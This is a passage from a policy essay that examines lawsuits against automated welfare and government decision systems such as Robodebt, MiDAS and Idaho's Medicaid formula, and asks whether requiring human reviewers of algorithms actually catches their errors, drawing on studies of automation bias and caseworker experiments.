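Public interest litigation aims to settle a legal question for others as well as the claimant. In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, a study of such cases, Fraser and Stardust (2025) name SyRI, MiDAS and Robodebt as systems that harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. They argue that lawsuits did more than any other check to expose these systems and bring change.

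SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch authorities combine up to 17 categories of data, such as tax, housing and benefit records. In February 2020 a court in The Hague found that the law authorising it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system selected people. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. Four years later parliament passed a law that lets public bodies and some companies pool data to fight fraud and organised crime. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". But the court had objected to weak safeguards rather than to all data-sharing, so a new law with better safeguards would not necessarily conflict with the ruling.

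In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that could issue fraud findings without an employee reviewing the file. The agency could then take the accused person's wages or tax refund. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings, it overturned 93% of them. The agency stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015, a few months after the first federal lawsuit, but the people it had accused waited much longer for compensation. Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that they could sue the state for damages, and the $20 million settlement followed that autumn.

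The agency kept using MiDAS, with employees making the fraud findings. Whether this was an improvement depends on how carefully they checked the software's output.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) follows the seven-year dispute over Arkansas's home-care algorithm. Officials called the algorithm "much more objective" than people and pointed to recipients whose hours had gone up. They also argued that the claimants had to finish the agency's own appeals before suing, but the state's Supreme Court rejected this argument.

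The agency made back payments to people who had lost care, but resisted an audit and did not want to withdraw the algorithm. A judge barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had not given proper public notice. The agency tried to reinstate it through an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. Arkansas moved to a different assessment method in 2019.

Because the ruling was about notice, the state was free to try again with the same algorithm, and the emergency rule was a fairly natural response. The claimants probably gained more from the delay, the back payments and the publicity than from the legal principle.

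### Robodebt: a lawsuit after other checks had failed

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds yearly figures. Robodebt divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and treated a mismatch as a sign of overpayment.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 over the first thirteen fortnights of a year and then claimed benefits for the other thirteen, when she had no work. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

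Several institutions noticed the problem with Robodebt early. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled more than once that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each one settled only one person's case. The department neither changed the scheme nor appealed to the next level, where a loss would have been public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee also reported on the scheme that year, and the press covered it widely, but according to Fraser and Stardust, none of this seemed able to stop it.

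In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton. The department cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it, so Legal Aid brought another case for Deanna Amato, who also claimed interest on money the government had taken from her tax refund. While that case was pending, the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone gave no legal basis for a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and agreed to court orders in Amato's favour.

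A class action followed, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was to begin. Fraser and Stardust report that the government agreed to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debt notices. It had already announced most of the refunds that May, while the lawsuit was under way, so the settlement's main addition was A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission later uncovered more about what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers used this to challenge the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

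A department can receive an ombudsman's report and change nothing, but when someone sues, it has to defend the legality of its method or concede. The Robodebt officials had no good defence. Fraser and Stardust conclude that "the threat of liability" finally made the difference. The timing supports their conclusion, because the government had withstood more than two years of criticism but changed course within months of the Amato case.

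The earlier checks may still have helped. Carney's reasoning gave lawyers a ready argument, and press coverage helped claimants realise they were not alone. Robodebt was also far more prominent than the staffing of a benefits office, so it is good evidence that publicity can fail without a lawsuit, but it can't show what a lawsuit would achieve on an issue that had received no publicity.

The settlements also did little to develop the law. Fraser and Stardust note that the judge's orders approving the first settlement created no binding precedent. The unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments from 2022 suggest that the government did not learn from Robodebt to check whether its other systems were lawful.

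### Idaho: a settlement still unfinished after nine years

In Idaho, the public health programme Medicaid pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in their communities. Around 2011 the state began using a new formula to set each person's yearly budget, and many budgets fell sharply. When people asked to see the formula, the state told them it was a trade secret.

The ACLU's Idaho branch sued in January 2012. According to Pi and colleagues, the trade-secret claim prevented the lawyers from challenging the formula's logic directly, so they argued instead that the state had violated due process because people could not contest a cut that nobody would explain. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a temporary order that barred the state from reducing budgets without adequate notice.

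The claimants eventually obtained the formula, which was a spreadsheet. Their lawyers said that errors in the data had led the state to discard about two-thirds of the records it planned to build the formula on. In 2016 the judge found that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. The state settled in January 2017 and promised to replace the formula.

Pi and colleagues report that the state had not fully carried out the settlement in 2026, fourteen years after the lawsuit began. They treat this as an example of "strategic concession and delay," a tactic in which an institution accepts a change and then postpones it.

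A more charitable explanation for the delay is that Idaho had a harder task. The Australian government could comply by stopping the averaging and returning the money, whereas Idaho had to keep setting budgets for thousands of people with very different needs. Replacing the old formula carefully takes reliable data, testing and the agreement of people who had good reason to distrust the state. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which can show that Idaho was late but much less about why. Even so, nine years is a long time to design a budget formula, and some of the people in the case have spent much of their adult lives waiting for it.

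Pi and colleagues conclude that lawyers should plan for enforcement as a separate stage, with monitoring and pressure after the settlement. This advice is sound but expensive, because a legal charity that spends ten years monitoring one state has less money for a case against another.

### Trade-secret defences

A claimant needs the formula to prove that it is wrong, but a court may want some evidence of an error before ordering the agency to disclose the formula. An agency can prolong this problem for years by invoking trade-secret law.

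A person can challenge an automated decision on due process grounds without knowing how the system works, because she only has to show that she has no means of checking the decision. In May 2017 a federal judge let a due process claim by Houston teachers go to trial because they could not verify performance scores that might get them fired. He did not order the supplier to reveal its method. In his view, the court could protect the trade secret and still strike down the school district's policy of relying on it. The district settled five months later.

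Under that reasoning, the agency that chose a secret product bears the consequences of the secrecy. An agency that expects such a ruling has a reason to demand access before it signs a contract. But the constitutional argument applies only to government. People who sue a private company usually have to get evidence through ordinary disclosure rules, as the patients suing UnitedHealth did.

The documents that UnitedHealth had to produce may be more useful for proving rubber-stamping than the code it could withhold, because staffing targets and instructions to reviewers are often better evidence of who really decides.

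### A ruling under appeal in South Africa

In May 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, for people with no income and no other grant. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and in many cases the results of automated checks on bank accounts and government databases were treated as final. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, writes that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022. A bank deposit could count as income even if it was a loan, and many database records were wrong or out of date.

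Software probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the government also set a very low income limit. But in January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found that the online application had an "ulterior purpose" of reducing the number of recipients. According to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), he concluded that officials had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to exclude people who qualified. He ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time.

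The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends an order until the higher court rules. The claimants complained that this left millions of people in limbo (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that compliance could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). The judges asked whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online. The claimants said that a third of the database checks were wrong and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026).

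While it waited, the government planned more automated checks. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) describes an October budget that extends the grant to March 2028 and introduces a data platform for checking recipients against other public records. The Treasury expects biometric enrolment and other verification to save R13.1 billion across several social grants over three years. It also cut the allocation for the distress grant because fewer people than expected had taken it up, the outcome Twala had criticised. In the same report, the Treasury estimates that the grant would cost about R74 billion a year if the ruling stands. That is roughly half the figure given in court, so the cost of complying is very uncertain.

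The lawsuit has also held up a political solution. By late November the social development department had finished a policy on permanent income support, but allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that the Treasury insisted the policy wait for the judgment. The Treasury already had doubts about the cost and might have found another reason to delay. Still, supporters of open politics can cite this as an example of a court case hindering broader reform.

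### A lost case in New Zealand that corrected a record

In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked New Zealand's justice ministry for a report of his criminal convictions. The ministry's software had replaced each conviction date with the later date of sentencing. Neither the court registry nor the Privacy Commissioner got the report corrected, so he applied for judicial review. Three days before a hearing in November 2024, the ministry sent him a new report without a column for conviction dates.

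The High Court refused Yorston's application because the ministry had fixed the problem. It also held that judges could not review the production of such a report, which it considered an "essentially mechanical" task. In February 2026, New Zealand's Court of Appeal disagreed on that point in *Yorston v Attorney-General*, holding that people can challenge these reports through judicial review. It still dismissed the appeal because Yorston already had what he wanted, but it accepted that the ministry had corrected his report as a result of his claim.

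The correction did not extend to the software. The ministry was still considering the underlying fault when the High Court ruled in January 2025, and it promised to prepare any future report for Yorston specially. Other people who were convicted and sentenced on different days presumably got reports with the same mistake. When the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused a further appeal in July, it shared the lower court's concern about errors in two kinds of report from the same system, one of which judges use in sentencing every day. But its decision, *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), ended the case without ordering repairs to the system.

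Counting wins and losses would therefore understate what the New Zealand case achieved. Yorston lost in all three courts, but his report is accurate and the next claimant has a useful precedent. The South African claimants won a sweeping judgment, but almost two years later most applicants had not benefited from it.

### How institutions respond to challenges

To look for wider patterns, Pi and colleagues collected disputes in which affected people made specific demands of an institution. They searched a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and press reports. They found 87 candidates and stopped at 43 cases, when new ones no longer added to their categories. Three researchers coded the cases and settled disagreements about 12 of them. The sample includes companies as well as governments, and protests and boycotts as well as lawsuits.

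They sort the institutions' responses into six tactics:

- Denying responsibility. Workday, which sells recruitment software, argued that only the employers using it made hiring decisions.
- Denying or playing down the harm, as Arkansas officials did when they pointed to people who had gained hours of care.
- Restricting who may complain or where. The city of São Paulo argued that Brazil's data-protection law did not cover facial recognition on its metro.
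- Defending the technology. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, called the algorithm that graded school exams in 2020 "robust".
- Hiding the evidence, as with Idaho's trade-secret claim.
- Conceding little or late. Amazon continued to monitor workers in ways a French regulator had fined it for while it appealed.

A dispute may get individuals money or a corrected decision, lead the institution to repair or abandon the system, or change a law or a wider practice. One dispute can produce several of these results, and an institution may compensate a few people to avoid changing the system. Other disputes change little or nothing.

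How quickly an institution changed its practice depended partly on whether it had an alternative. The British government dropped its exam algorithm within the year, after protests, because schools had already submitted teachers' assessments. In three other disputes that ended quickly, Pi and colleagues also found that the harm was obvious and an alternative was easy to adopt.

Suppose a court ordered the invented benefits agency to stop using its software. With 100 caseworkers left, the agency could still handle half its applications. With 20, it could handle only a tenth, and 360,000 people would have to wait. A judge who saw that would probably let the software keep running while the agency worked on improvements. A court victory can therefore achieve much more early in a gradual delegation, when few people have a reason to sue.

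### What American courts required

Giulia Cusenza, a legal scholar, examined 44 cases about government use of AI filed in US state and federal courts since 2010. She found them mostly through two public databases. She reports in The Regulatory Review's *What Do U.S. Courts Say About the Use of AI?* that judges decided almost exclusively on procedural grounds, particularly due process.

She derives six requirements for agencies from the violations that courts found: clear notice with reasons, a workable appeal, access to relevant information, human oversight, public comment when a system amounts to a rule, and proper assessment of the system before and during use. She presents them as a way for agencies to "shield their use of algorithmic systems from judicial review".

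An agency that follows this checklist would treat applicants much better than Michigan or Idaho did. But the benefits agency could probably meet all six requirements with its software and 20 caseworkers. If most rulings concern procedure, an agency that loses in court will most likely improve its procedures while delegating as much to software as before.

Cusenza studied what judges required, and her summary does not follow the agencies afterwards. Idaho shows how far apart the two can be.

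### What practitioners expect from lawsuits

Fraser and Stardust interviewed twenty Australians, including barristers, solicitors, policy advisers, academics and consumer advocates, for about an hour each. They found the first participants through their own contacts and asked them to suggest others, so the sample leans towards people who already take this kind of litigation seriously.

Almost all participants saw some role for litigation, and the litigators were the most optimistic. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said that a successful case shows that a law applies and gives other people in the same position something to build on. Kate Bower, a consumer advocate, described litigation as "the last stop" when other forms of advocacy have failed. David Lindsay, a legal scholar, pointed out that lawsuits come after the harm, while regulation might prevent it.

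Carney, whose tribunal rulings had failed to stop Robodebt, was pessimistic for a different reason. Courts reviewing a government decision can generally consider only whether it was lawful, so he would rather improve review by tribunals, which can consider whether it was the right decision. His experience suggests that tribunals would also need a way to make a department apply a ruling to everyone it affects.

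The legal scholar Vicki Sentas warned that litigation can have "perverse effects" by cementing an unjust practice. A judge may declare the practice lawful, or the legislature may respond to a narrow victory by passing a statute that authorises it. Sentas continues to work on such cases despite the risk.

The interviews are useful evidence about tactics and obstacles, such as the risk of having to pay the other side's legal costs. They are weaker evidence about results, because Fraser and Stardust recorded participants' judgements and did not measure agencies' behaviour.

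### Hidden cases and missing comparisons

All this evidence comes from disputes that somebody noticed. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources favour prominent incidents. Cases in which an agency quietly settled with an applicant, or beat one who had no lawyer, would rarely appear in their data. A new claimant therefore can't estimate her chance of winning from the success rate among famous cases.

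There is also no comparison group. Governments sometimes abandon software without a ruling, because it works badly or a new minister dislikes it. After public and official criticism, New Zealand gave up a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse. To estimate how much lawsuits add, a researcher would have to compare challenged systems with similar ones that nobody took to court. The sequence of events in Robodebt is fairly convincing evidence that litigation had an effect. The effect of lawsuits is harder to isolate in Arkansas, where they coincided with public outcry.

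A withdrawal may not last either. Pi and colleagues note that similar systems can reappear elsewhere after an institution abandons one, so a study that records only the withdrawal will overstate the success. The Dutch data-sharing law came four years after the SyRI ruling, by which time many such studies would have ended.

### Agencies that nobody sued

The largest benefit of a court victory might be deterrence, which would not show up in any of these cases. An official in Ohio could read about Michigan's losses and cancel a similar project before it harmed anyone. The three studies can't detect this because they start with existing disputes or with people who work on disputes.

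Warnings do reach other agencies. In *Automation under review* (2026), the New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson tells public bodies that the Yorston ruling puts them on notice, and that errors by automated systems are open to judicial review. The firm extends the point to AI, although the case concerned ordinary software that retrieved records. Such advice could lead an agency to check its systems, but it does not show that any agency has done so.

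Older research on human decision-making is mixed. Lucinda Platt, Maurice Sunkin and Kerman Calvo (2010) studied local authorities in England and Wales and found that judicial review challenges tended to precede better performance. Simon Halliday's *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law* (2004) examined how three English authorities handled applications from homeless people. He found unlawful decisions even though all three had been to court often. Both studies concern authorities with direct experience of litigation, so neither establishes how litigation affects an agency that has only read about it.

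A researcher could use the Idaho case to test for deterrence. The 2015 appeal ruling binds federal courts in only nine western states, so the researcher could compare the notices that Medicaid agencies sent before and after it, inside and outside those states. If notices improved more where the ruling applied, deterrence would be a likely explanation. The researcher could also count caseworkers. Because the ruling was about notice, an agency worried about a lawsuit would have good reason to rewrite its letters but little reason to hire anyone.

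## Does a human reviewer restore human control?

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting its software accuse people of fraud automatically, but it kept the software and had employees make the findings. Courts, regulators, standards bodies and purchasing offices often choose this kind of remedy because it costs less than giving up a system and keeps a person accountable for each decision.

Studies of human review give mixed results. Call screeners in one American county overrode many faulty scores, but benefits caseworkers in a recent experiment accepted wrong answers to questions that most of their colleagues could answer unaided. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states increasingly use AI to help run benefit programmes and reduce caseloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

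### Green's objections to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, fourteen stress that officials may override the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

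Green's main objection is that these rules depend on abilities people often lack. Those that call for meaningful involvement generally require a reviewer who can override the software, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. But US judges who could depart from risk scores often did so to detain defendants whom the software had recommended releasing. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance on software but doesn't eliminate it.

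The reviewers' skills may also be poorly matched to the task. An agency usually buys software because it expects the software to outperform its staff in some way, and then asks the same staff to catch the software's mistakes. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

Green also objects that a weak safeguard can make a bad system acceptable. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and that the court's worries about errors and bias still apply if it does.

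Oversight can also shift blame onto the human reviewers. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The companies behind the system also blamed the officers. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

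Some of Green's evidence is open to interpretation. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation may know something the score leaves out, so departing from the recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. Green's stronger point is that the rules themselves rarely cite evidence that reviewers can do what the rules require.

### Early experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. A caseworker might refuse a claim because the software wrongly recommends refusal, or overlook a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. Much of the early research involved pilots and other people who monitor machines. In a 2010 review of that research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

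Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied how people respond to algorithmic advice in public-sector decisions in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

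The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from minority backgrounds, of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

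These experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically trust a machine more than an expert. They are weaker evidence that people review machines well, because participants may have trusted both too much. Selective adherence would also be hard to see in an agency's records. If a caseworker corrected errors for applicants she sympathised with but let the same errors pass for others, her overall override rate could still look acceptable.

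*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and offers the choice of participants as one explanation for the mixed results. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the decisions and earned more by hurrying. Studies of professionals doing their usual kind of work found weaker evidence of bias or none.

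### The call screeners in Allegheny County

The most encouraging field study comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take reports of possible neglect or abuse and decide whether someone should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20 by predicted risk to the children. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the program labelled the investigation "mandatory", but staff could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

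The county later discovered that the program had read some database entries as zero, so it had shown staff scores that were too high or too low. Nobody could ethically have shown staff wrong scores about real children as an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to see whether staff noticed the errors. It compared the scores staff saw with the scores the program should have shown, using data on 11,802 cases.

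Staff did not follow the program blindly, or they would have treated all cases with the same displayed score alike. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation and only about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement. The county opened a child-welfare case after more than half of the investigations into underestimated cases, but after only 15% of the others.

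Staff found false alarms harder to override. They sent 57% of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory" for investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They overrode the other 43% of wrong labels, even though each override needed a supervisor.

Neither figure reliably measures how many errors staff caught. A family may need a visit for reasons no score includes, and the county investigated about 45% of cases overall. Many of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless staff were using information the program had missed.

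De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's true history. They had time to read those records and had learned the job before the program arrived. The program also gave no explanation of its scores, so staff had no summary to rely on instead of the original data.

### Caseworkers who review chatbot answers

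Unlike a tool that outputs a number from 1 to 20, a language model can present a wrong answer in fluent sentences with plausible reasons, which makes the answer more believable.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how suggested answers affected the accuracy of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with every question. The suggestions appeared to come from a chatbot, but the researchers had written them into the test in advance, which let them set the accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

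On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 percentage points. But on questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without help got 38% right, and seeing the wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group could answer. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds.

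Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not change significantly with its quality. Experience made little difference.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. With chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate, they scored about 76%, so they would have done much better by copying every answer. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Human review can therefore make a very accurate system less accurate, so it is not a simple safety net.

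The experiment probably understates what caseworkers can do with proper resources. The researchers asked them not to use outside help, and the caseworkers spent a little over half a minute on a typical question. On average, they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. Still, they were trained in the field, and many gave up correct knowledge when they saw a confident wrong answer. This weakens the view that automation bias mostly affects bored online workers.

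Staff approval is not good evidence either, as a trial at Colorado's labour department found. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a language model for the officials who decide unemployment claims (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send both sides follow-up questions. The model drafted these questions, and the official could edit, delete or add to them.

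The trial used real past claims and compared three sources of questions: the model alone, officials with the model, and officials without it. Quality reviewers assessed the results. The model's questions were much better than those in the historical files, and officials rated the system highly. But the system did not improve quality or save time compared with the unaided officials in the same trial. Presumably the unaided officials also did better than the historical files, perhaps because people take more care when they are being studied.

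The Colorado officials edited questions rather than approving refusals, so the trial doesn't measure how many wrong decisions they would catch. But it does show how an agency could fool itself into concluding that people and software worked well together, either by surveying its staff or by comparing results before and after installing the model.

### Why the results differ

Access to independent information probably explains much of the contrast between Allegheny County and Los Angeles. Allegheny's hotline staff could check a suspicious score against a family's records, while caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment had only the question, the suggestion and their memory. The benefits agency's caseworkers would be somewhere in between, since they have the applicant's file but no time to call an employer.

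How easily a reviewer can check a recommendation also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. If the benefits software reports that an applicant earned too much in March and links to the payslip, a caseworker can verify that in seconds. If it reports that her file resembles other fraudulent files, the caseworker would need to investigate the whole claim. A rule that only requires "an explanation" treats these cases alike.

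The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many workplaces add this kind of effort by accepting agreement with one click but asking for a written reason and a manager's approval for an override.

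Blame can have a similar effect. If a caseworker overrides the software and pays someone who turns out to be a fraudster, the mistake is clearly hers. If she approves a wrongful refusal, she can say that she followed the recommendation, and the applicant may never complain. The Detroit arrest shows that this excuse may fail once a case becomes a scandal, but few wrongful refusals become scandals.

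Finally, reviewers get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. If the same holds for benefits files, improving the software will make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

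### What review catches at the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits software makes 400,000 recommendations a year and gets 5% of them, or 20,000, wrong. If the 20 caseworkers catch 30% of those errors, they correct 6,000, and the other 14,000 wrong decisions go out with a human signature. All figures in this example, including the catch rates below, are invented.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions signed | Wrong decisions per caseworker |
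|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 18,000 | 900 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 14,000 | 700 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 80% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 200 |

Even the 30% row may understate the agency's errors, because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation. If caseworkers wrongly overturn 1% of the 380,000 correct recommendations, they add 3,800 errors and the total rises from 14,000 to 17,800. At about 1.6%, they create as many errors as they remove. The Los Angeles results suggest that this could happen, though caseworkers with a full file should do better than people answering a quiz.

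A fair comparison should also count the mistakes people make without software. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of US food assistance denials are incorrect. If the agency's 200 original caseworkers had made 30,000 mistakes a year, the new arrangement would be more accurate despite its weak review.

The agency could get the same result by improving the software, since a system that was wrong 3.5% of the time would produce 14,000 errors without any review. If the only purpose of review were to catch errors, better software would probably replace the last 20 caseworkers eventually.

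But accuracy is only one reason to want a person involved. None of the experiments measured whether reviewers could still explain a refusal, object to an unjust instruction or do the work without the software.

The agency might do better by reviewing fewer files. Suppose the software could identify the 40,000 applications where its decisions were least certain, and these contained half of the errors. The 20 caseworkers could spend the old 48 minutes on each. If they caught 80% of these 10,000 errors, they would correct 8,000 instead of 6,000, and they would keep some skill in handling difficult files. But nobody would review the other 360,000 applications, which legal limits on solely automated decisions might not allow. The plan also depends on the software correctly identifying where it is likely to be wrong, so the agency would need to check a random sample of the rest.

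### Can better rules make review real?

People who favour human review reply that most of its failures come from poor working conditions, which an agency can change. They propose planting errors for reviewers to find, setting a minimum review time, protecting reviewers who override the software, and publishing override rates. Researchers have tested parts of these ideas, mostly outside benefits offices.

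Planted errors can train reviewers as well as measure them. In later experiments, Wolfe's group gave people short practice rounds with common targets and immediate feedback on each answer. This helped people keep finding targets when the targets became rare again. The benefits agency could begin each week with a set of files in which half the recommendations were wrong, and tell caseworkers straight away what they had missed. Searching an image is simpler than judging a benefits claim, so the agency would need to run its own test before relying on the method.

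A minimum review time helps only if people use it to think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in a 2021 experiment with 199 people, who received AI advice on making meals healthier. One design made them wait for the advice, another made them decide before seeing it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But participants least liked the designs that worked best, so an agency that chose a design based on staff feedback might pick a less effective one.

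Asking caseworkers to decide first also uses up the time the software was meant to save. If the agency did this at the old pace for even a random 5% of applications, it would need about ten more caseworkers.

Reviewers have protected authority only if managers can't punish them for disagreeing with the software in good faith. The Allegheny County study suggests that formal authority has some value, since staff overrode many wrong labels even though they needed approval. The study can't show how many more they would have overridden without that requirement. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the mechanisms that researchers should evaluate. An agency that wants balanced decisions could ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, so that agreeing is sometimes as much work as overriding. It would also have to drop performance targets that reward agreement, such as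 the one UnitedHealth allegedly set for the length of patients' care.

Public override rates would let outsiders spot an agency whose staff almost never disagree with the software. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others. But an agency under pressure to show independence may override more often just to raise its rate. European guidance already treats near-constant agreement as a sign that a decision may be solely automated, and Green objects that this encourages disagreement without making it more accurate. The agency should therefore also publish how many overrides were right. If it reported 8,000 overrides and an audit found that 6,000 were correct, the public would know that review had also introduced 2,000 mistakes.

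Green accepts that better design can probably improve oversight to some extent. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency must publish evidence that its reviewers can oversee the software, and then get public approval, before using it. The evidence need not be expensive. In the Los Angeles experiment, 125 caseworkers each took one 45-question test, and a government buyer could require something similar before signing a contract.

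One test before purchase would not be enough, because reviewers change. The Allegheny County data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the program began, and cover staff who had learned to assess families without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join after a tool arrives will be as good at noticing its mistakes. Real use may also differ from a trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use an assistive chatbot less as a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles went on. New caseworkers at the benefits agency would need regular practice without the software to become good reviewers, and the agency would have to pay for it every year.

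## Can harm spread over many small decisions be challenged?

Suppose fifty agencies adopt the software that the invented benefits agency uses, and each follows every law on purchasing, notice and human review. Together they cut their caseworkers from 10,000 to 1,000 and wrongly refuse 200,000 more applications a year. Each of those applicants can appeal, and some will win. But the country also has 9,000 fewer caseworkers who can process applications by hand, and no agency broke the law by cutting its share of them.

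Courts mostly deal with disputes in which one party has injured another. A loss that builds up across fifty agencies doesn't fit that pattern well. Fraser and Stardust write that litigation struggles with collective, systemic harms. Pi and colleagues found that a dispute's outcome depends partly on how tangible the harm is and how easily people can attribute it to someone.

### Obstacles to suing fifty agencies

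In US federal courts a claimant needs standing, which means a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how strict this is. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts, because no outsider had seen the alerts in the other 6,332 files.

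A wrongly refused applicant has lost money, so she is like the 1,853 class members who had standing to sue in *TransUnion*. Most of the 20 million people who apply to the fifty agencies each year are closer to the 6,332 who lacked standing, because a caseworker spent only 4.8 minutes on their files but reached the right result. Someone who plans to apply next year could ask for an order to prevent harm, but *TransUnion* requires the risk to be imminent and substantial, and her added risk of a wrongful refusal is about 1%. A citizen who worries that the state can no longer manage without software shares that complaint with everybody. Judges call this a generalised grievance, and federal courts won't hear it. State courts and courts in other countries can be more generous. English judges, for example, often hear campaign groups with a "sufficient interest" in a matter.

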